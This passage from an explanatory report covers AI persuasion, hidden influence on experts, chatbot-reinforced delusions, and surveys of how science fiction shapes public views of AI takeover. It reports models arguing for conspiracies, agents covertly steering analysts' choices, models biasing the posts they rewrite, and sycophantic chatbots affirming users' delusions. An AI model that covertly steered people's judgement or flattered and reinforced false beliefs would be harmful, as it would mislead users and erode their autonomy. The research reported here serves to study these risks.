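A customer running a campaign chooses what the model argues for, as the researchers did in the persuasion experiments, but within limits set by the model's maker. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models asked to argue for conspiracy theories could raise belief in them about as readily as they could lower it. Instructing the models to say only accurate things greatly weakened the effect, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. But makers can't control every model. In the *Science* study, a small model that anyone can download became as persuasive as GPT-4o when a second program picked the best of its possible replies.

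### Influence that people take for their own judgement

People may be easier to steer when they have asked for help than when someone is trying to change their politics. For Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to do a statistical evaluation of an imaginary advice programme for farms. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the trial. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. The researchers secretly told each agent which option to favour, chosen at random, and told it not to distort the data.

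The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had already stated the opposite preference switched in 60 per cent of cases. Afterwards, 77 per cent reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. About half of those who answered a questionnaire felt the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

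An analyst loses little by giving way when both options are reasonable, which probably explains some of this. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation, where 54 per cent backed expanding the programme to every farm if the agent favoured it, compared with 36 per cent if it didn't. Still, these were experts who could have refused at any point.

AI can also affect memory, which the Puppet Master attacks in *Ghost in the Shell*. Zakon.kz's *ИИ способен менять воспоминания человека* describes an experiment in which 331 people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and read an AI-written summary a day later. After accurate summaries, 83.6 per cent of answers about the video were correct, compared with 44.8 per cent after false ones. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can distort eyewitness memory, so this effect isn't unique to AI. The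 researchers also put the errors in the summaries deliberately, and misremembering a detail of a car accident is a much smaller change than remembering a daughter who never existed.

AI can also influence opinion without anyone intending it. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes an Oxford-led study in which language models rewrote social media posts. Even when told to keep the meaning, models from different companies shifted posts in similar directions, such as towards gun control and away from the death penalty. In simulations of online networks, these small changes gradually moved opinion. The researchers also rebuilt a feature of the platform X that uses the model Grok to explain posts, and found that it supported anti-abortion posts more than pro-choice ones. They traced the imbalance to one line in which X instructed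 Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. The platform was responsible for that line, but the drift in the rewritten posts is more like *The Machine Stops*, where there may be no one in charge.

### Dependence and delusion

In *Mrs. Davis* and *Agency*, people grow attached to an AI that helps them, as some real users do. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had nearly a thousand people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants decided how long to spend, so lonely people may have used it more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These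 figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or the symptoms.

Doctors have begun to publish individual cases of what the press calls "AI psychosis". *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode itself to drugs. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

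*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. But she also had a fever and hadn't slept for a week, so it's hard to say how much the chatbot contributed.

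Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism they call provisional. A vulnerable person brings a strange idea to a chatbot, which tends to agree with its users (a fault called sycophancy) and sometimes makes things up. The person returns with a firmer version of the idea and gets more agreement. If this is right, the idea comes from the user and the chatbot strengthens it, whereas WOTAN gives its captives their beliefs.

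The company that makes the chatbot still has a part in this, because training can increase sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI hadn't intended the flattery, but said afterwards that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Plaintiffs have made stronger claims than doctors have. On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has pointed to its protections for younger users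 and said that "no system is perfect". No court has yet found the allegations true. A state also would not have to prove that ChatGPT makes anyone psychotic to win its claim that OpenAI misled consumers about safety.

To show that chatbot use makes people ill, researchers would have to follow similar people with different levels of use and see who became ill. Case reports can't do this, because they begin with people who are already ill. The best-supported claim at present is that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion in someone who is unwell or vulnerable. Researchers don't yet know whether it can cause one in a healthy person.

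### What is real in the stories

No existing technology can take control of a person's will in an afternoon, join people into a group mind or move a person into a computer. Real persuasion also has no equivalent of the sudden cure at the end of *The War Machines*. If someone changed their mind after talking to a chatbot last month, switching off the chatbot would not undo whatever remains of the change.

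The stories about steering are more realistic, especially those in which people willingly adopt a product and don't notice how it affects their decisions. Like Serac in *Westworld*, the analysts in Anthropic's trial often repeated a machine's arguments without crediting it, but they could still reject its advice and sometimes did.

The evidence is weakest for an AI with ambitions of its own, like WOTAN's. No AI system in these cases chose for itself what people should believe. The aims behind the influence came from researchers, campaigns and platforms, or emerged from training that nobody designed for the purpose. Tests for instrumental goals have so far found only mild and inconsistent signs of them. However, nobody told the analysts that their agent had a preference, and they would probably have followed that preference just as readily if the agent had formed it on its own.

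## Does science fiction change what people think of AI?

Researchers have randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot and found that a nine-minute conversation can change their opinions. Few have tested stories about AI this way. Most studies compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, and those groups differ in many other ways.

Watching science fiction seems to make little difference by itself to what people think of AI in general. Heavy viewers are keener than others on uploading human minds, and the most devoted fans are more opposed to weapons that choose their own targets. These results don't fit the common worry that films simply frighten people.

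### How a story might change a belief

*Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals slowly shapes beliefs about the real world. The American researcher George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s by comparing heavy and light television viewers. Heavy viewers thought they were more likely to encounter violence, as if the world were more like television drama. No single programme has to be persuasive to have this effect. Someone who has seen many stories in which computers turn on their makers may come to expect the same of real ones, without remembering where the idea came from.

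The links in this research are usually weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1, and some may not be effects of television at all. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed people in high-crime and low-crime neighbourhoods of Toronto. After they accounted for local crime rates, heavy viewers were no more afraid overall than light viewers. People in dangerous districts watched more television and also had more to fear. Every survey of science fiction viewers has to deal with the same kind of problem, because something else could explain both what people watch and what they think of AI.

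Gerbner studied television as a whole, but later researchers argued that each genre has its own recurring messages. Regular viewers of hospital dramas and of *Star Trek* may watch the same number of hours but learn to expect quite different things.

*Narrative transportation* means being absorbed in a story, which may make the story's ideas more persuasive. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this in 2000 with a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl in a shopping centre. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about psychiatric patients and public safety matched the story. Telling readers that the story was fiction made no difference. The usual explanation is that absorbed readers don't stop to argue with what they read.

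Science fiction may change readers' beliefs less than realistic fiction does. David Rapp and colleagues found that people used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from an everyday one. When a setting is obviously invented, readers may keep the story's facts separate from what they believe about the real world. If so, they would be less likely to believe in a telephone that hypnotises people than to believe a false claim about road safety in a crime novel.

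David Kirby, who studies how scientists and film-makers work together, argues that a film can act as a prototype for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The audience sees people using a working device and sees why anyone would want it. For *Minority Report* (2002), the engineer John Underkoffler designed a computer that Tom Cruise's character controls by moving his hands in the air. Underkoffler later helped found a company that built such systems.

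Kirby credits even a horror film, *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), with creating enthusiasm for virtual reality. In the film, virtual reality experiments turn a gentle gardener into a genius who wants to rule the world. He moves his mind into a computer network, and the film ends, like Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", with telephones ringing everywhere. Cases like these are good evidence that films interested engineers and investors, but Kirby didn't measure whether ordinary viewers changed their minds.

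### Do viewers want to upload their minds?

In February 2024, the firm Qualtrics conducted the survey closest to the subject of mind capture, questioning 1,015 American adults for a team of communication researchers. Respondents rated their support for developing technology to upload human minds to a computer, from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). The average was 1.72, slightly closer to opposition than support. They also reported how often they watched science fiction films or programmes, from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day).

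Each step up the viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support on the 0 to 4 scale (the coefficient is unstandardised). Someone who watched science fiction nearly every day would therefore score about 0.9 points higher than someone who hardly watched it, if they were the same in age, sex, income, religion, politics and the other characteristics the researchers measured. That is nearly one of the four steps between strong opposition and strong support, a large difference for a question about television habits.

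The researchers also asked regular viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching, as a measure of transportation, to test whether immersion explained the link between viewing and support. It apparently didn't for mind uploading, where the link remained at 0.27 points per step after they allowed for immersion, and immersion itself predicted no extra support.

People who watched more science fiction liked mind uploading more, but the overall link between viewing and believing that anyone would develop it was too small to distinguish from zero. More absorbed viewers did think its development slightly more likely, by 0.09 points per step on a scale from 0 to 3. The lack of a clear overall link fits poorly with the idea that films make a technology seem workable.

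They were more inclined to expect terraforming (altering another planet so that people can live there), which the survey included for comparison. Support for terraforming and expectation of it both rose with viewing, and absorption seemed to account for most of that link.

Support for uploading was linked to watching science fiction, but not to the total time people spent watching films and television. Following news about science and technology predicted support more strongly than watching science fiction did, at 0.42 points per step. People who like to keep up with technology may simply be the ones who like the idea of uploading.

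The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether the viewing or the attitude came first. Respondents who rarely watched science fiction were automatically given a score of zero for absorption, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being absorbed from the effect of watching at all. "Science fiction" also covers stories with very different lessons. In the *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero", two dead lovers are happily reunited in a simulation, while in "White Christmas" a man keeps digital copies of people as imprisoned servants.

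An earlier Finnish project had found a similar pattern. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants. In the pilot study, 268 Americans recruited online read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each to a computer, until his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. The story is a version of Hans Moravec's robot surgeon in which the patient operates on himself.

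Participants rated their agreement with twelve statements about science fiction, such as one about being a major consumer of it. Those with higher scores were much more likely to approve of what the scientist did. People who cared about moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more. Laakasuo and colleagues also varied whether the mind in the story went to a chimpanzee, an android or an artificial brain, and whether the body died, but these changes did not explain the results.

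Older participants condemned mind uploading more than younger ones. A passage quoted in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* suggests that people who meet the idea early, through books and films, get used to it. That is plausible, but age is also associated with health, religion and experience of computers. The study didn't randomly assign people to early exposure, so it can't show that exposure caused the difference.

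Another reason to be cautious about these answers is that the scientist uploads himself by choice, and nobody in the story owns the computer or wants anything from him. There was no operator in the 2024 question either. Someone could support both projects and still refuse to let CelestAI upload them.

### Killer robots

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents complain that the name exploits people's memories of *The Terminator*. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment that tested this complaint.

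According to their account on the political science site Good Authority, they questioned a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered this before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

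The phrase made no difference to people's opinions. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey, and concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear people already had. Reminding people of films had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, but those who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the survey had reminded them first.

That last result is the most interesting because the reminder was randomly assigned. It suggests that fiction can affect the opinions of people who know a lot of it when something reminds them of it. But the effect appeared only among the most dedicated fans, and a result from a small part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than the main result. The experiment also didn't control how many films people had seen. When respondents explained why they feared the weapons, few mentioned science fiction. They talked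 more about morality and what might go wrong in battle.

Heavy viewers therefore seem to favour mind uploading and oppose autonomous weapons. General enthusiasm for technology can't explain both attitudes. Uploading is supposed to extend its users' lives, while the people targeted by autonomous weapons gain nothing from them.

### AI in general

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the same people twice, which few other studies have done. They questioned a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. This let them test whether science fiction viewers' attitudes changed more than other people's, as well as whether they differed to begin with.

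They found no overall link between watching science fiction and supporting AI. Frequent viewers were not significantly more or less supportive in March, and their support didn't change differently from other people's by the autumn. Following technology news did predict a small rise in support. The study found that science fiction viewers favoured AI only if they also followed technology news, but other researchers have since cited it as showing that viewers favour AI in general.

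Among people who regularly followed technology news, those who often watched science fiction had a predicted score of 2.89 out of 4 in the autumn, compared with 2.30 for those who rarely watched it. Among people who paid no attention to technology news, the two groups' scores were almost equal. The researchers suggest that mostly favourable news coverage encouraged fans to remember the helpful machines and dismiss the menacing ones.

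Talking about technology was associated with the opposite change. Frequent viewers who often discussed new technology with family, friends or colleagues had a predicted score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did. Perhaps people talk more about murderous computers than helpful ones. Together, these combinations explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes, and other studies would need to replicate them before anyone relied on them.

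Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* and its computer, Skynet, came up most often, but only 35 people mentioned either, and ten named HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A further 13 per cent described AI as a danger in some way, and 56 people, about 3 per cent of the sample, brought up a takeover or the end of the world. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name a fictional AI but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous.

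Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2022 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. From a list of things AI might do, 228 people (19 per cent) chose taking over the world, and 624 chose replacing human jobs. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to choose a takeover than people who didn't. They were more likely to mention lost jobs and surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

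Nader and colleagues report that people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a possible takeover. In their published counts, 24 per cent of people who found entertainment realistic believed this, compared with 19 per cent of those who found it unrealistic. That five-point gap could easily arise by chance, and the researchers' test may have found a significant result because it also included undecided people.

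Among people with an opinion, 83 per cent of those who found entertainment's portrayals of AI realistic were optimistic about its future, compared with 64 per cent of those who found them unrealistic. The first group was also much more willing to imagine having an affectionate relationship with an AI. They may have been thinking more of films such as *Her* than of *The Terminator*. Among people who rated *Her*, 54 per cent found it realistic.

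Both American surveys took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, when many people had never had a conversation with a computer. In 2020, people had few sources for their opinions of AI besides fiction and the news. If fiction had little overall influence even then, it seems unlikely to have much more now that people can judge AI by using it. But a chatbot that talks like a film character may make the films seem more relevant.

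### When people say that fiction influenced them

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys commissioned in the winter of 2022–23, with about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. The surveys described four kinds of story about AI in war, adapted from a British survey known as "Scary Robots". In the uprising story, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. In the dominance story, AI gives its owners better weapons.

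Most people knew these stories. They said the story about dominance had influenced them most. The story about an uprising usually ranked second, except in Japan. When asked whether popular culture had affected their views on regulating such weapons, 57 per cent of Indians, 51 per cent of Americans and 39 per cent of the French said yes. In Japan, 51 per cent were unsure.

Bode and colleagues then asked people to explain how science fiction had influenced them. The answer was "I don't know" for 42 per cent of Americans, half the Indians, 58 per cent of the French and 76 per cent of the Japanese. A few gave specific answers, such as a French respondent who said the Swedish series *Real Humans* had shown the need for laws to control abuses by AI and by people. Many others said AI needed regulation but didn't mention a story.

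People are poor judges of what has influenced them. They may credit a film with a view they already held, or forget the film and keep the view, as cultivation theory predicts. The survey therefore shows that many people believe fiction matters to their opinions, which is all it claims to show. Another common fear among respondents was that malicious people would use AI for their own ends, which the survey's list of four stories had not singled out. Tobias Vaughn fits that description better than WOTAN does.

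### What happens when researchers choose the film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine saw *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his service robot. Another 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who investigate a man building a time machine.

After seeing the robot film, the students had a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot was. Those with a clearer idea felt that such robots were more relevant to their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later.

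Random assignment supports only the first of these links, because the researchers chose who saw the robot film but not who would feel connected to robots. Another trait could explain why the students who felt connected were more willing to use one. Such a chain can also exist when the two groups hardly differ in their average willingness. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large difference. The robot in *Robot & Frank* also doesn't take over anyone's mind, so the experiment didn't test the kind of story this report covers.

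Appel and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment in which people read either a short story about a robot or a leaflet with no story. The story made the robot seem more human and less eerie. Together these experiments suggest that a sympathetic story can make a strange machine more acceptable, but they don't test whether a hostile story makes it less acceptable.

A 2021 experiment by James Bingaman, Paul Brewer and two colleagues came closer to answering that question. They showed people pictures of either menacing fictional AIs, such as Skynet and the robot Ultron, or friendly helper robots. The accompanying text described AI either as progress or as a danger that might escape control. Support for AI was highest when friendly pictures went with the hopeful text and lowest when menacing pictures went with the warning. The pictures seem to have had their effect partly by reinforcing the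 text. But a picture has no plot to absorb people, so the experiment mainly shows how a news article might use fiction.

A 2018 thesis by Obozintsev found that presenting AI as progress or as a danger barely changed people's opinions. Participants still mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from films when they wrote about AI. As in the 2020 survey by Brewer's group, people drew examples from films, but the films did not clearly determine their opinions.

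### Why would frightening stories make people keener?

Most of the uploading stories in earlier sections are about people who are trapped, yet the people most likely to have seen such stories are the ones who favour uploading. The simplest explanation is self-selection: people who are curious about technology both choose science fiction and welcome new inventions. The strong link between following science news and supporting uploading is consistent with this. The 2024 researchers controlled for news habits, age, income and much else, but they did not measure how adventurous people were before they began watching science fiction, and that trait could explain the whole pattern.

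Causation could also run the other way, since someone who hopes to live for ever in a computer has a reason to look for stories about it. This can't explain much of the result unless many people feel strongly about uploading, which seems doubtful, but it might apply to the most dedicated fans.

Films may also make people like AI more by making it familiar, since people often dislike what they can't picture. The robot experiments found this, and the Finnish researchers interpret their own results the same way. But familiarity doesn't always help. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' views of AI science and scientists didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more people were using AI. Those views were more negative than views of science in general or of climate science, and the strongest worry was about unintended consequences.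 Some people may have grown fonder of AI as they used it while others grew less fond, which a national average would hide, but use alone clearly didn't reassure the public.

Excitement is the explanation closest to Kirby's argument. A film has to make its technology impressive before it can make it frightening. In *The Matrix*, the socket in Neo's head imprisoned him, but it also lets him learn kung fu in seconds, and a viewer may leave wanting that ability more than fearing the imprisonment. But if excitement were the main reason, the most absorbed viewers should have been the keenest on uploading, and in the 2024 survey they weren't.

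Viewers may also distinguish a technology from the people or machines that control it. A fan of *The Matrix* might approve of uploading minds as long as someone like Miss Kizlet isn't running the computer. None of the surveys included a question about this distinction.

Self-selection probably explains a good part of the link, since it has the strongest evidence and could produce the link even if no film changed anyone's mind. The panel study supports this explanation, as it found no overall change in attitudes associated with viewing. But it covered only about six months, between March and October. Adults who had watched science fiction since childhood might have absorbed its lessons long before the first interview and had little left to learn.

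### An experiment on mind capture

No published study appears to look separately at stories in which a machine captures human minds. Nader and colleagues came closest when they asked about *The Matrix*. Of the people who rated it, 51 per cent called its portrayal of AI unrealistic and 29 per cent realistic, while 18 per cent called it positive and 25 per cent negative. But the researchers didn't test whether people who had seen the film had different beliefs about AI from those who hadn't. The surveys on uploading asked about the technology but not about which stories people knew.

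*The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes studying future technologies by assigning people to controlled versions of an imagined future and recording how they respond. The method is meant to predict how people would react to the technology itself, but it could also be used to test the effects of a story.

The researchers would need new short films, because it would be hard to find many adults who hadn't heard of *The Matrix*. Each film would have the same characters, setting and length. In the first, an AI captures people's minds through their telephones. In the second, it attacks them with armed robots. In the third, a human cult leader captures minds through the same telephones, and in the fourth, the AI is helpful and nobody is harmed. A fifth group of viewers would watch something unrelated. Comparing the AI with the cult leader would show whether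 it mattered that the captor was a machine, and comparing capture with attack would show whether the loss of one's own will had an effect beyond that of an ordinary robot war.

Afterwards, participants would estimate the chance of an AI takeover and say how they thought one would happen. Someone who had seen the telephone film might come to expect hypnosis or start to worry about persuasion, a more realistic danger. They would also answer the uploading question from 2024. If Kirby is right, the film about capture might raise both support for the technology and fear of AI, and a survey with only one question about "support for AI" would not detect both effects.

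People can give opinions about an imaginary future without acting on them, so the experiment should also observe behaviour. Participants could do a task with advice from a chatbot, as the analysts did in Anthropic's trial. If the film made them warier, they should follow the advice less often when it was poor. If they rejected good advice just as readily, the film would have made them suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

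Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one with *Robot & Frank*, because answers about uploading varied a great deal from person to person in the 2024 survey. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 points between two films, the researchers would need about 400 people in each of the five groups, or 2,000 in total. They should question everyone again weeks later, because the effects of fiction don't always fade. In a 2007 study, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that a story's influence on beliefs had grown after two weeks.

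Even a perfect version would test the effect of only one film, so it would be better evidence about transportation than about cultivation, which is supposed to take years. To test cultivation, researchers could recruit people who seldom watch science fiction and pay a random half of them to watch an episode of it every week for a year. They would pay the other half to watch something else, such as crime drama. Some people would drop out, and some would look at their phones while watching, but the researchers would at least know that the viewers hadn't chosen the genre themselves.

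## How do people use these stories to think and argue about AI takeover?

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest to find out how people use films when a conversation turns to the future. Surveys are less useful for this, though they can measure whether people who watch science fiction like AI more than other people do.

The students were aged 19 to 23. None was taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Half gave interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025, when many had used it. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad future and a good one with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student actually expected.

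Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had also brought it up unprompted. They may still have been right, because people can mention a film without believing anything in it.

About a third of the students used a film as shorthand, assuming the interviewer knew it. One described her worst distant future as "Like the Matrix!" Some hadn't seen the films they relied on. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said, and another had picked up the idea of a takeover from friends and internet jokes.

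Using a film's title as shorthand leaves a lot out. *The Matrix* contains a war, a prison of pods, a false world and agents who can take over anyone's body, and the student's answer doesn't show which of these she had in mind. Vicsek and Pinter treat the film as shorthand for machines subjugating people, and *The Terminator* as shorthand for machines exterminating them. Used that way, *The Matrix* no longer stands for control of minds in particular, since Colossus subjugates people without controlling their minds. The same student later said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were the first images that came to her, but that when she thought about it she didn't expect such things to happen.

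### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter found that the students could describe bad futures in far more detail than good ones, which they call the AI futures *imagination gap*. One student imagined a world in flames, a civil war against robots, a machine dictatorship and survivors living in smaller civilisations. He said this vision probably came from a film whose title he didn't know.

The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and domestic. Healthcare would be better, robots would wash the dishes, and people would control their houses by voice. Hardly anyone could name a film to help, and the few suggestions were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*. *Elysium* is an odd choice, because its machines that can cure any illness are reserved for rich people who have left everyone else on a ruined Earth. Some students seem to have borrowed the pleasant early scenes of films, before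 anything goes wrong.

Vicsek and Pinter blame a shortage of hopeful stories. They think this shortage has political consequences, because people can hardly work towards a future they can't picture. A few students made the same complaint. But disaster may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever films people have seen. One student pointed out that a world where everyone is satisfied offers little drama, and readers have long preferred Dante's *Inferno* to his *Paradiso*. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a comparison group who knew few films about hostile AI, and such people would be hard to find.

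The students could picture a disaster without expecting it. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and most of the others believed it exaggerated a real problem. They usually placed the dramatic dangers 100 to 200 years away, far enough off that nobody would have to act on them now.

A few students had reacted against the films' gloom by viewing AI more favorably. If this is common, it could help explain why surveys find so little overall link between viewing and attitudes, because viewers who became more optimistic would offset those who became more fearful.

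The second group of students relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. In 2021 and 2022, students had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but three years later that belief had almost disappeared. Some felt that using a chatbot had shown how exaggerated the films were, while others wondered what would come next if it could already talk so well.

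The sample was small and unrepresentative, and all the students lived in one city. The two groups were also made up of different people, so ChatGPT may not explain all of the contrast between them. Older people, or people who work with computers, might draw on other things. No student mentioned a Hungarian story, perhaps because Hollywood dominates science fiction in Hungary.

### Losing a war or losing oneself

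The students' bad futures were mainly about uprisings, dictatorship, uselessness and loneliness. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had already looked for such themes in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, and sorted them into four pairs of hopes and fears. Each hope can turn into the paired fear, depending on who has control. For example, people who use machines to live longer may stop being human, and people who build powerful weapons may have the weapons turned on them.

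The same year, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported in *Scary Robots* how 1,078 people in the UK reacted to all eight ideas. Respondents rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern. They also rated how likely each idea was from 1 to 10, and the table counts scores of 8 to 10 as likely.

| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
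|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Improve medicine until people can live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Make people too reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
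| Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer AI to each other | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |

More people were concerned about alienation than about an uprising, though fewer than half as many had heard of alienation. Inhumanity, the fear behind the Cybermen, was the least familiar idea, yet 38 per cent found it concerning. People evidently don't need to know a story to dislike what happens in it. But they thought an uprising was more likely than alienation or inhumanity, so familiarity may be more closely related to what people expect than to what they fear.

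None of the eight statements mentions a machine controlling anyone's thoughts. The statement about an uprising doesn't mention an attack either. A computer could become more powerful than people by steering them, as Rehoboam does. Cave and colleagues also admit that their descriptions of obsolescence and alienation overlapped. So the survey shows that many people feared losing themselves or each other to machines, but it can't show whether they feared this more than being attacked.

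Mind capture doesn't fit into any one of the four pairs. The Cybermen promise a life without disease, Forster's Machine provides ease, and Mrs. Davis is nearly the perfect friend. In each case the machine gains control by offering people something they want. Respondents seem to have sensed this, because they were more concerned than excited about a perfect friend, which Cave and colleagues had meant as a hope.

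*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports similar worries about relationships in a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Forty-six per cent expected AI to weaken personal relationships, and 22 per cent expected it to strengthen them. In South Korea, 61 per cent expected AI to weaken them. Forty per cent of the whole sample had learned about AI from films or television shows. An Australian wondered whether AI might be the beginning of the end "a la Terminator", while a South Korean who expected life to become more enjoyable was afraid of losing what makes people human.

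Both surveys took place long before most people had talked to a chatbot. A more recent YouGov poll, from mid-2025, found 43 per cent of Americans concerned that AI might end the human race. But that question doesn't measure fear of a takeover without extinction, as in Landru's world, where everybody stays alive and contented under a computer's rule.

### Can a story be evidence?

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to using these films to think about AI. He wrote that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people asked more than half the time whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought this was a mistake even for people who knew the stories were fiction.

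Part of his argument is that a forecaster can admit to not knowing how something will happen, but a novelist has to choose, and each choice makes the story more vivid and less likely to come true. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance of an AI takeover, then a 1 in 5 chance that the machines keep people alive as captives, and then a 1 in 10 chance that they keep those captives in a simulation. The chance of all three is 1 in 500, even though the whole story is easier to picture than the word "takeover" alone.

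He also thought that people start from what a film shows them and don't move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 typically guessed 25, and those who had seen 65 typically guessed 45, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

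The students in Budapest reasoned about films in much this way. One said that the films all contained a little truth but were "terribly amplified", which suggests that a sensible viewer should expect a milder version of the plot. For *The Terminator*, that would be a smaller war that happens later. Reasoning this way wouldn't lead a viewer to imagine an assistant that slightly changes the advice it gives to fifty analysts, because nothing in the film hints at one.

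Yudkowsky's objection is sound when somebody uses a film to judge how likely an event is, but weaker when the film is only meant to raise a question. Philosophers use Robert Nozick's experience machine, which is as fictional as the Matrix, without supposing that anyone will build one. Similarly, even if CelestAI is improbable, the story raises a worthwhile question about whether people consent freely when a machine has shaped their circumstances.

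There is some evidence that people do use fiction this way. Vicsek and Pinter cite earlier British research by Jenny Kitzinger, who found that most people did not treat films about biotechnology as a simple guide to what would happen. Several of the students in Budapest said that dark stories raise important questions about control, dependence and autonomy, even when their plots are exaggerated. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the researcher Nina Beguš defends fiction as a "public space for experimentation and reflection" because it doesn't have to match real technology.

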